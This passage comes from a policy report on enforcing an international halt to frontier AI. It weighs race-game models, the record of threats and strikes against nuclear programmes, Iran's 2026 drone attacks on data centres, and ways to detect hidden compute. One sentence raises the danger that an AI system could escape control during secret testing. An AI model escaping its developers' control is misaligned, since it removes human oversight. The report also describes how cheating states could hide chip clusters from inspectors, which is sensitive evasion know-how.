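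Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that the other will, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. They disagree with Yudkowsky about air strikes, and write that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

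The 11% comes almost entirely from the choice of 10. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a trust dilemma, but with their numbers the threshold is 33%. They start with the prisoner's dilemma above and cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because it could cause catastrophes. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination, and raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. Each revision is reasonable, but nobody has measured any of these values, and a small change in them can restore the prisoner's dilemma.

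*The Manhattan Trap* contains an example of a state that would race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing is then the smaller risk for the United States, even though it endangers everyone. Katzke and Futerman answer that the two states can agree to stop, which removes the 20% risk. But a leader who is confident of controlling the AI and doubts that a rival would dare attack might still prefer to race alone, and a penalty is meant to deter such a leader.

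Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for penalties against states that break an agreement. They write that inspections let a state see what its rival is doing, while enforcement changes what the rival gains by breaking the agreement. Because that gain could be so large, they think the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They are undecided about sabotage, which could give safety research more time but could also lead to war or push states to build AI that is good at seeking power over an enemy.

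### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe AGI worth *V*, of which the other state receives a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Deploying first beats coming second when

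*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × π)

The first state and the second suffer the same catastrophe, so *D* cancels out when a state compares the two positions and does not appear in the formula. A worse catastrophe therefore does not discourage deployment.

A penalty that falls only on the first state does not cancel out. If *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and *S* = 0, a state deploys once AGI is worth more than 2. If it also expects to face a penalty of 10 when its AGI proves unsafe, it waits until AGI is worth 12. Sharing the prize also raises the threshold. Without the penalty, giving a quarter of the prize to the other state doubles the threshold to 4, and with an equal split no prize is large enough to make a state rush. This supports pairing any threat with a promise to share the benefits of AI, since a state that expects to lose everything by coming second may accept almost any penalty.

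Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race because they make different assumptions about what happens if one state waits. In Tan's formula, the other state deploys at once and takes the same risk, so waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it does. Tan's assumption fits two states that are both about to finish, while the other fits a race with years to go, when a halt would also be easiest to arrange. Nobody knows how far off the finish is, and Tan accepts that nobody can observe π or *D*.

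There is a little evidence about how people behave in such games. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff. It also raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

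Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. In a later, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, but that result was less consistent. The experiment suggests that seeing a rival stop may reduce unsafe choices more than increasing an already large penalty. But the players faced a random setback in a game, and heads of government facing an air strike might respond very differently.

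### A dash before the deadline

A ban with a start date gives developers a reason to finish before it takes effect. None of these models includes a deadline, but Tan describes a similar situation, in which a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. A start date could put every developer under that kind of pressure at once.

The harm from rushing before a halt depends on whether developers have spare chips to add or precautions left to cut, and on whether they can keep the systems they finish. If ordinary development carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each month and rushed development 3%, six months' notice of the halt would add about 11 percentage points to the risk, which could be more than the halt later removes. A week's notice would add about half a point.

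The MIRI draft allows 120 days for registering chips. If large training runs stayed legal during that period, one very large data centre could perform a thousand times as many operations as the draft's ceiling allows. Governments could prevent this by freezing large training runs on the day they announce the agreement and counting the chips afterwards. They could also refuse to exempt any model finished after negotiations began. Developers would still see a treaty coming during negotiations, so some rush to train models before it takes effect is probably unavoidable unless the leading companies have already agreed to slow down.

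### A move to covert programmes

A developer that expects punishment may keep working and hide it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can respond. When racing is moderately dangerous, mutual pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When racing is dangerous enough, pacing survives any delay, because a firm that cheated undetected would still risk its own future.

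In their model, hidden AI causes no harm until the firm deploys it. This omits the important danger that a real system could escape during testing. A secret project would have no outside evaluators to notice the warning signs.

Still, a hidden project can be less risky than an open one, because it has fewer chips and staff and may never reach a dangerous level. For example, if open development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a hidden project that reached a dangerous level would have a 40% chance of causing one, then hiding the project raises the risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of reaching that level. The more compute dangerous AI requires, the less likely a hidden project is to reach it.

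Enforcers can make secret projects less attractive by allowing a legal alternative, such as approved research under inspection, and by being lenient with developers who confess early. They can also protect and reward staff who report a secret project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that attacks on the wrong data centre become more likely once states have started hiding projects, so enforcers should not be too quick to punish.

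### Dispersal and protection of facilities

Developers can also make their projects harder to destroy by spreading them across several sites. If an attack on one site has an 80% chance of success, attacks on five separate sites have only a 33% chance of destroying all of them. If any surviving site could carry on the work, the attacks would be less than half as likely to stop the project as they would be if it had only one site.

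Splitting a project up slows it down because the chips have to exchange data over long distances, so at first it might help the halt. Splitting becomes dangerous once developers can train advanced models well on scattered chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that to happen eventually, so they doubt that threats of sabotage can stop AI permanently.

Better protection has a different drawback. A project with strong security and many AI agents fixing flaws in its software might resist cyberattacks and infiltration. Missiles would then be the only threat left, so a government could no longer start with a small act of sabotage and would have to choose between doing nothing and risking war.

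An agreement could counter both responses by making declared sites safer than hidden ones. Enforcers would promise not to attack any registered data centre that inspectors can visit, and reserve force for unregistered ones. Owners would then have a reason to keep their chips together at registered sites. Enforcers would have to keep that promise during political disputes, or owners would start to scatter their chips again. Dismantling data centres and chip factories, which the MIRI draft rejected, would leave less to disperse. Barnett and Scher compare dismantling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies destroyed existing ships.

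### The most cautious developers leave first

A threat most affects developers who already worry about safety, the law or their reputation. Those who ignore it are likely to be the ones who take the most risks. *Racing to the Precipice* can't show this, because its teams differ only in capability and all weigh risk the same way.

If three developers are equally likely to finish first, and their chances of causing a catastrophe if they do are 5%, 10% and 30%, the overall risk is 15%. If a ban stops only the two more careful developers, the risk becomes 30% times the chance that the reckless one finishes, so the ban reduces risk only if that chance is below one half. A reckless developer that relied on the others' published research and models might well fail to finish, but one with its own chips and staff might still succeed.

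Careful developers can see this too, and it gives them a reason to stay in the race. A developer that believes its own methods are safer than its rival's has an extra reason to finish first, which grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears. Tan calls this effect a "saviour premium". Several developers may each believe their own methods are the safest, and they can't all be right. Appeals to conscience could then make the most worried developers speed up.

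A halt can avoid giving the lead to the least careful developers by binding them first, or by binding everyone on the same day. A company or state can also protect itself by promising to stop on condition that named rivals stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that careful developers gain a competitive advantage if enforcers reliably make breaking the rules leave developers worse off than following them. To do that, enforcers have to start with the developers who are hardest to reach, some of whom may be in countries with nuclear weapons.

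## What past threats and strikes achieved

Governments have threatened and bombed one another over weapons programmes since the 1940s. These cases allow a rough estimate of how often a threatened state gives in. In several of them, a state responded to an attack by working in secret.

### How often a threatened state gives in

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change an existing situation, such as control of a piece of land, and threatened force if it refused. The dataset excludes threats made during a war, threats against rebel groups, and warnings against actions the target had not yet taken. It includes threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, because the targets could not be sure of that at the time.

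A demand to close working data centres would fit this definition. A warning not to build any would not, since that is deterrence.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%. Sechser did not count partial compliance as success, nor cases where the threatening state took what it wanted by force after a refusal, as the United States did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

| Type of threat | Cases | Full compliance |
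|---|---|---|
| Threatening state spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Threatening state spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Threatening state had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Troop mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres followed the threat | 162 | 50% |
| No such show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

These comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the cases. The 18% rests on only 33 threats, so allowing for chance alone, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The last two rows are also ambiguous. Mobilising troops may itself convince the target, or governments may mobilise only when they are already serious.

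*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) finds that nuclear compellence succeeds 30% of the time. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 threats, finds that nuclear-armed states succeed no more often than other states, even against opponents with weaker nuclear forces. According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly's book puts the success rate of strong states at about a third.

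With success rates like these, a threat reduces overall risk only if its failure would do limited harm. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% on the present course and 5% under a halt that holds. If attempts succeed 41% of the time, an attempt lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of catastrophe after a failure stays below 13.5%. At a success rate of 18%, that limit falls to 11.1%, so an attempt would raise the overall risk if failure added more than 1.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Both success rates may be too high, because a halt has to last for decades and Sechser's measure of compliance does not require that.

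### Why strong states fail

Strong states may make harder demands, which would lower their success rate even if strength helped. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) offers another explanation. A state that gives in to a threat may look weak and invite more demands, so it needs compensation for that loss, such as a payment or a smaller demand. Strong states tend to underestimate the loss and offer too little. Sechser's example is from 1939, when Finland refused to hand over territory to the far stronger Soviet Union, which then invaded.

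Demands that endanger a government's survival are especially likely to fail. *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that a state that can still resist will probably not agree to its own demise under any credible threat. A government that expects superintelligence to determine who rules the world may see a demand to halt AI development as a threat to its survival.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best precedent for supporters of force, because a nuclear-armed power reversed something it had already done. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after the United States threatened to attack them. But the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. This fits Sechser's explanation and suggests that a threat meant to stop AI development would need to come with a substantial concession, such as the enforcers halting their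 own development too.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Few threats in Sechser's collection concern a technology that a state is still developing, so attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not explain who held back. According to a record of the study, another team reran the main analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. That rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

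Individual cases suggest that retaliation matters more than this. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that the United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it partly because of the potential military consequences. Indian leader Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute. The dataset includes attacks that states only considered, so fear of retaliation could have little effect on whether states plan attacks but still stop many of them from carrying the plans out.

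Every non-nuclear state that suffered an attack on its nuclear facilities was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered or built a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks it inconceivable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. Enforcement of an AI halt could be just as uneven. If American leaders would bomb a Chinese data centre but not a British one, China would have good reason to see the halt as directed against it.

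States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programs modestly, and wartime attacks delayed them less because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The most useful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when they were hardest to justify under international law. Under MIRI's proposal to draw the red line at gathering chips, presidents would also have to decide whether to strike early, when force is hardest to justify.

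### Iraq: a destroyed reactor and a secret programme

Osirak was a research reactor in Iraq that France had supplied and the IAEA monitored. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Dan Reiter disputes the long-standing claim that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor proved that preventive strikes work, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Although the programme was very inefficient,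 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later.

Iraq might have become dangerous even without Israel's 1981 raid. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer writes that the reactor was meant to give Iraq the skills it would need if it later obtained a better reactor that nobody inspected. Its war with Iran also gave it other reasons to want a bomb. But after Israel destroyed the reactor, which inspectors could visit, Iraq moved its nuclear work to places closed to them. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), a classified assessment by the US State Department's intelligence branch had predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors and that the attack might do more harm than good.

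During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but missed some because it didn't know they existed. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in January 1993, which Fuhrmann says significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. Force was more useful here in support of inspectors than on its own, but Iraq let the inspectors in only after losing a war.

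### Syria: a strike that seems to have worked

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was not yet running. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate militarily. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, counts the raid as a success and notes that investigators found no plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

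Several things made this case easy. Syria depended on one building and on foreign help, and it had no nuclear weapons. Israel also said nothing in public before the attack and did not officially admit it until 2018, so Syria's government could leave it unanswered without the humiliation of ignoring a public challenge. An AI halt on Yudkowsky's terms would require a public threat made well in advance. President George W. Bush thought the raid would be easy, but he had refused to have the United States carry it out because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning.

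In the same Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A beginner may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state partway along may give up or become more determined. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a stronger reason to finish, so a strike may speed up its programme. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to confirm it. If it also holds for AI, force would work best on countries with small programmes and worst on the United States and China.

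### Iran: two rounds of bombing

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban. They write in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that "this method has worked before," referring to the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Events since then have made Iran a much less reassuring example.

Before the bombing, Iran had the means to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly, but American intelligence agencies consistently judged that it was not doing so, according to Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*. Iran may have hoped that this position would protect it, but *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that it invited an attack. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began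 bombing that morning and they never got there.

The United States joined in about a week later. Its weapons included fourteen huge GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs, according to Global Security Review's *How US and Israeli Attacks on Iran Will Reshape the Future*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. But an early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than six months, according to *Military force may have delayed Iran’s nuclear ambitions*.

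The biggest gap in what the strikes achieved was Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the bombing began. The IAEA can no longer establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If Iran still has all of it, it could make nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing.

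A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). More than five months later, officials and experts told the New York Times that the conflict may have slowed Iran's nuclear programme but had not stopped it (Jakes, 2026, *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) likewise describes badly damaged sites and a stockpile that may have survived.

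Iran's behaviour has also hardened. In June 2026 Western officials judged that the risk of a secret Iranian bomb was higher than before the first strikes, according to a second-hand account in The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. In July American intelligence analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports. By September they believed Iran was determined to go on fighting, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). By then President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes as a new source of alarm.

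The attackers have suffered heavily too. After six months of war, Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the fighting was draining American weapons stocks and political support, as Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*.

As of November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

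Supporters of force can fairly point out that nobody has reported an Iranian bomb, and that the strikes may discourage other countries. RAND's commentary *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) makes the argument about discouragement, but treats Iran as a possible exception because it has already invested so much. Horschig's *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (2025) argues that the strikes did not set back diplomacy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both appeared before the second war. It may take years to learn whether other governments decided to avoid a weapons programme or to hide it better.

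### Libya and North Korea: what happened after a deal

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state. Diplomacy will* (2025) mainly credits American diplomatic pressure. Others give more weight to the invasion of Iraq nine months earlier, or to the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October. Muammar Gaddafi's government also wanted sanctions lifted and had been talking to Britain and the United States for years. The case therefore supports combining pressure with a reward, but it can't show how much the fear of attack contributed.

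In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. NATO was responding to his attacks on the rebels, not to any breach of the 2003 deal. North Korea's government nevertheless said that the deal had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Iraq gave threatened governments another reason for distrust. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended years before. Both cases are examples of the danger Pauly describes, that a state will fear punishment even if it complies.

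North Korea shows that a deal can restrain a nuclear programme for years and still fail. In 1993, after inspectors found irregularities, it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the US defence secretary, later said the United States had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Instead, the two countries reached the Agreed Framework in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and now has several dozen.

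Those eight years were worth having, and neither side fought a war to get them. But an AI halt that collapsed after eight years might leave the world with unused chips and a secret project well under way.

### Agreements with little force behind them

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution article looks at 11 countries where diplomats tried to reverse a nuclear programme, and finds that they achieved no reversal only in India and Pakistan. This is generous to diplomacy because it counts North Korea's temporary freezes in its favour. Governments have also used strong pressure without threatening to attack. In the 1970s the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work by threatening to withdraw military protection and nuclear supplies. Cutting off a country's AI chips would be similar pressure, though it would have less effect on a country that makes its own.

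The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked for a time. Iran shipped out about 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspections in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Ten years of threats and sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, so the deal doesn't show that goodwill alone works. However, inspectors knew where the uranium was while the deal was in force, which they have not known since the bombing.

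The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows the danger of agreements without inspections. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about a year of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but hid a huge expansion of weapons work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior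 scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but some Soviet officials didn't believe it. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it had stopped. The MIRI draft provides for intrusive inspections, but it also gives the United States and China a veto, which would recreate part of the problem if either cheated.

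The same Soviet government behaved very differently under a 1987 treaty with inspectors, in which it and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and neither had to threaten to bomb the other's factories. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory to check what came out. The inspections don't explain all of the difference, because missiles are also easier to count than microbes.

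### Iran's attack on data centres

The first well-documented military strikes on large commercial data centres came on 1 March 2026, when Iran's retaliatory drone attacks damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). An attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by destroying transformers, generators or cooling equipment.

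Banks, payment companies and other customers lost digital services, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. Iranian state media justified the Bahrain strike by saying the site supported American military and intelligence work.

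The strikes show that attacking a data centre is fairly easy, and stronger walls or anti-drone systems may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. They are much weaker evidence about whether such attacks can end AI development, because the targets were cloud computing sites in two small countries and the leading companies train most of their frontier models elsewhere. Investors have also kept investing in data centres in Saudi Arabia and Oman. The damage affected people who had nothing to do with the war, and an enforcer would have to expect the same at any site that serves banks as well as AI developers.

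These attacks also show how a state might respond to strikes on its AI industry. The United States has most of the world's compute, and some of it is abroad, within range of hostile states. If American aircraft bombed a Chinese data centre, China would have many similar targets to strike in return. Sites inside the United States are safer, because attacking them would be a far more serious escalation.

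### How well these cases apply to AI

Sechser's success rates could overstate or understate how well threats would halt AI development. Governments usually threaten states they expect to beat, so their record against weak states may overstate their chances against strong ones. But the rates may also miss successful deterrence, because no dataset can list the governments that considered a nuclear programme and quietly dropped the idea for fear of an attack. A standing threat over AI might prevent projects in the same way.

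There are few examples of threats or strikes against great powers, so the record is thinnest for the two countries that an AI halt most needs to bind. Only 20 of the 242 pairings of threatening state and target in Sechser's data involve two major powers. Nobody has carried out a successful preventive strike on the nuclear programme of a state that already had the bomb. Fuhrmann reports that some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s and that Soviet leaders seriously considered striking China in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq came closest in 1991, when it fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, but they missed by a long way.

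AI models would also be easier to save from a strike than nuclear material. A bomb needs a certain quantity of uranium or plutonium, which nobody can copy, while a developer can copy a model's weights onto a few drives and keep them in another city before an attack. Iran seems to have kept even its uranium, though its enrichment plants were in ruins.

The hardware is a better target. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips, and a country that loses 100,000 of them may be unable to buy more. Enforcers who controlled the chip supply could turn a short delay into a long one. But the delay would shrink if research continued. With the compute needed for a given capability falling by a factor of three each year, a developer that took two years to rebuild would need only a ninth as many chips to regain its earlier capability.

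Giving up frontier AI would also do more economic harm than giving up nuclear weapons. A country can have nuclear power stations without building a bomb, and few businesses would lose anything if it never built one. Frontier AI already writes software and does research for paying companies, so a government that stopped developing it would give up income as well as military power. Threats would therefore be harder to enforce than they were against Libya or Syria, and the reward for complying would have to be larger.

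## Whether violations could be detected

Enforcers have to find a secret AI project before they can punish it. The earlier example of a target's choice used a 70% chance of detection only as an illustration. The real chance depends on what a cheating government has to hide, which could be a building full of chips, a forbidden calculation on chips that inspectors already watch, or a few researchers with a good idea.

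*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, surveys ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Scher and Thiergart assume they are dealing with a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, but would have to let inspectors into their data centres, because most of the less intrusive methods need years of development.

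| Method | What it shows | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips already sold | Needs political agreement more than new technology |
| Satellite images | Large sites, often while under construction | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | In regular use |
| Electricity records | Heavy loads that run day and night | Clusters behind a factory's meter or with their own generator | Utilities use them to catch power thieves |
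| Visits and cameras | How many chips a known site has | Sites nobody knows about | Established |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that are offline or have had their keys stolen | Not yet in use for export checks |
| Power sensors on chips | Whether the work looks like training | Some disguises, and all hidden chips | Tests on single chips |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects and their aims | Small, loyal or automated teams | Established in other fields |

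### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. More than 80% of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a search would mostly find data centres that aren't used for AI. AI chips also come from very few suppliers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered site, and governments could shut any factory that refused to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

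Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold the rest. Governments could trace more chips by demanding sales records that Epoch AI can't see, but they would have to trace far more. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. That run would be a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement and would need fewer than 1 in 200 of the untraced chips.

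Once inspectors know where chips are, they can check serial numbers and put cameras on the racks and exits. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that governments could start such inspections within a year. A less intrusive method is to have each chip respond to signals from servers in known places. The response can't travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is nearby. But anyone who extracts a chip's secret identifying key can make another machine respond in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable state. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still lists checking location by response time as novel and on-site inspection as established.

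### Large data centres

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Coloured smears in the images showed that the fans were turning. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

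Workers began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Those twenty months would be useful advance warning for anyone enforcing a red line at gathering chips, which MIRI proposed in its criticism of MAIM.

The estimate of how many chips are inside is much less precise. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, a gap about five times the 20,000 chips needed for Parshall's two-year run. Huawei could add or remove 20,000 chips without an analyst noticing from above, so someone would have to go inside and count them.

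Compute is concentrated by owner as well as by place. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Inspectors could therefore cover most of the world's compute through a handful of companies, most of them American. The United States would have to open far more sites than China, so China may accept a treaty more readily. But China's small share doesn't rule out cheating, since 20,000 H100s is only a quarter of what Horinger already has.

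Ordinary competition has been making compute easier to monitor by concentrating it in larger data centres. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A ban would reverse this trend by giving violators a reason to spread their compute across smaller sites.

### Small hidden clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide 5,000 chips at one site, which would draw about 6 MW. Twenty such sites could share a training run that needs 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it.

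Parshall looks for much smaller clusters through the electricity grid. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 homes, so they would be very hard to hide in an ordinary house. They also run all night, when most businesses are closed. In a sample of 796 large buildings, only six had a load close to that steady.

This method has a good precedent. In the early 2010s, about 4,000 hidden cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing electricity, and Parshall estimates that each used about as much as a 16-chip cluster. To find the theft, the power company compared the electricity entering each line with the total on its customers' meters, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

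Electricity records would catch states less easily than they catch cannabis growers. A violator could put the chips behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power, where the extra load wouldn't stand out. It could also generate its own power. Parshall leaves private generators for later work, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more. A cheating government may also control the power company whose records the inspectors need. Electricity records are therefore more promising against companies than against states.

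Random visits could help, because a network of many clusters has many chances to be caught. If inspectors visit a fraction *f* of the possible buildings and *n* of those buildings hide a cluster, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

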